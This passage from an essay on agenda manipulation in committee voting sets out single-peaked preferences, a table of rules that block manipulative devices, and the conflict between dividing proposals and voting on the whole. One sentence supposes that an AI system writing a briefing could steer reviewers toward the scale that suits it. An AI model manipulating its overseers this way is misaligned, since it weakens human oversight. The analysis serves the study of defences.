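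The library board shows why this kind of agreement can be enough. If the members line up the projects as longer hours, new books and roof repair, Ana's and Ben's rankings are single-peaked. Cleo's is not, because she puts books, the middle option, last. If discussion led her to prefer books to longer hours, with the roof still her favourite, the three members would still have different first choices, but books would beat each of the other projects. Ana's choice of voting order would then no longer affect the result if everyone voted sincerely.

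The study compares people before and after a whole event, so it cannot separate the effect of discussion from the effects of the briefings and experts. Its organisers also worked to keep the material balanced. If an AI system wrote the briefing, discussion might lead reviewers to agree on the scale that suited the system, and a new dimension introduced after the discussion could divide them again.

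### Which rule blocks which device

In this table, "partly" means that the rule makes the device harder to use or catches only some of its results.

| Rule | Adding or stressing a dimension | Adapting to past votes | Combining questions | Splitting linked questions | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-subject rule or right to divide | Partly | No | Yes | Can make it worse | No |
| One dimension per draft | Yes, if the scales are fixed | Partly | Yes | Can make it worse | No |
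| More votes for more dimensions | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Final vote against the baseline | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, for results worse than the baseline | No |
| Agenda fixed in advance | No | Yes, if reviewers look ahead | No | Partly | No |
| Right to reopen | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Independent or rival descriptions | Partly | No | No | Partly | Mostly |
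| Random grouping | No | No | Yes, for designed groups | Can make it worse | No |
| Hidden preferences | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Little |
| Discussion before voting | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

A developer cannot simply adopt all ten rules, because some conflict. Cooter and Gilbert's test requires reviewers to say which questions they see as linked, and those answers would help a proposer design harmful groupings of questions. Discussion also reveals reviewers' preferences to the proposer, unless the proposer is excluded. An agenda fixed in advance leaves no place for motions to reopen. If undoing a change takes as many votes as making it, a high threshold can also lock in a mistake, although the developer could let a simple majority restore the baseline.

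The most serious conflict is between dividing questions and judging the whole. The two approaches give opposite answers in both of the main examples.

| Proposal | Separate votes | One vote on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| More overriding and more reasoning | Both fail 1–2 | Passes 2–1 |
| Wider power and no log | Both pass 2–1 | Fails 1–2 |

Using both approaches does not remove the conflict. If the panel divides each proposal first and then votes on the result against the baseline, it keeps the baseline both times. B and C lose their trade, and Gita and Iris lose the wider power with a log, which would have beaten the baseline 2–1. Voting in sequence, starting with the wider power, would preserve that option but not the trade.

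If the panel votes on the whole package first and lets reviewers divide it afterwards, later votes will reverse the trade. Once (6,7) is in force, A and B would vote to undo the extra overriding, leaving (4,7). A and C would then vote to undo the extra reasoning, returning the panel to (4,5). Forbidding later division would preserve the trade, but also every other package the proposer designed to pass.
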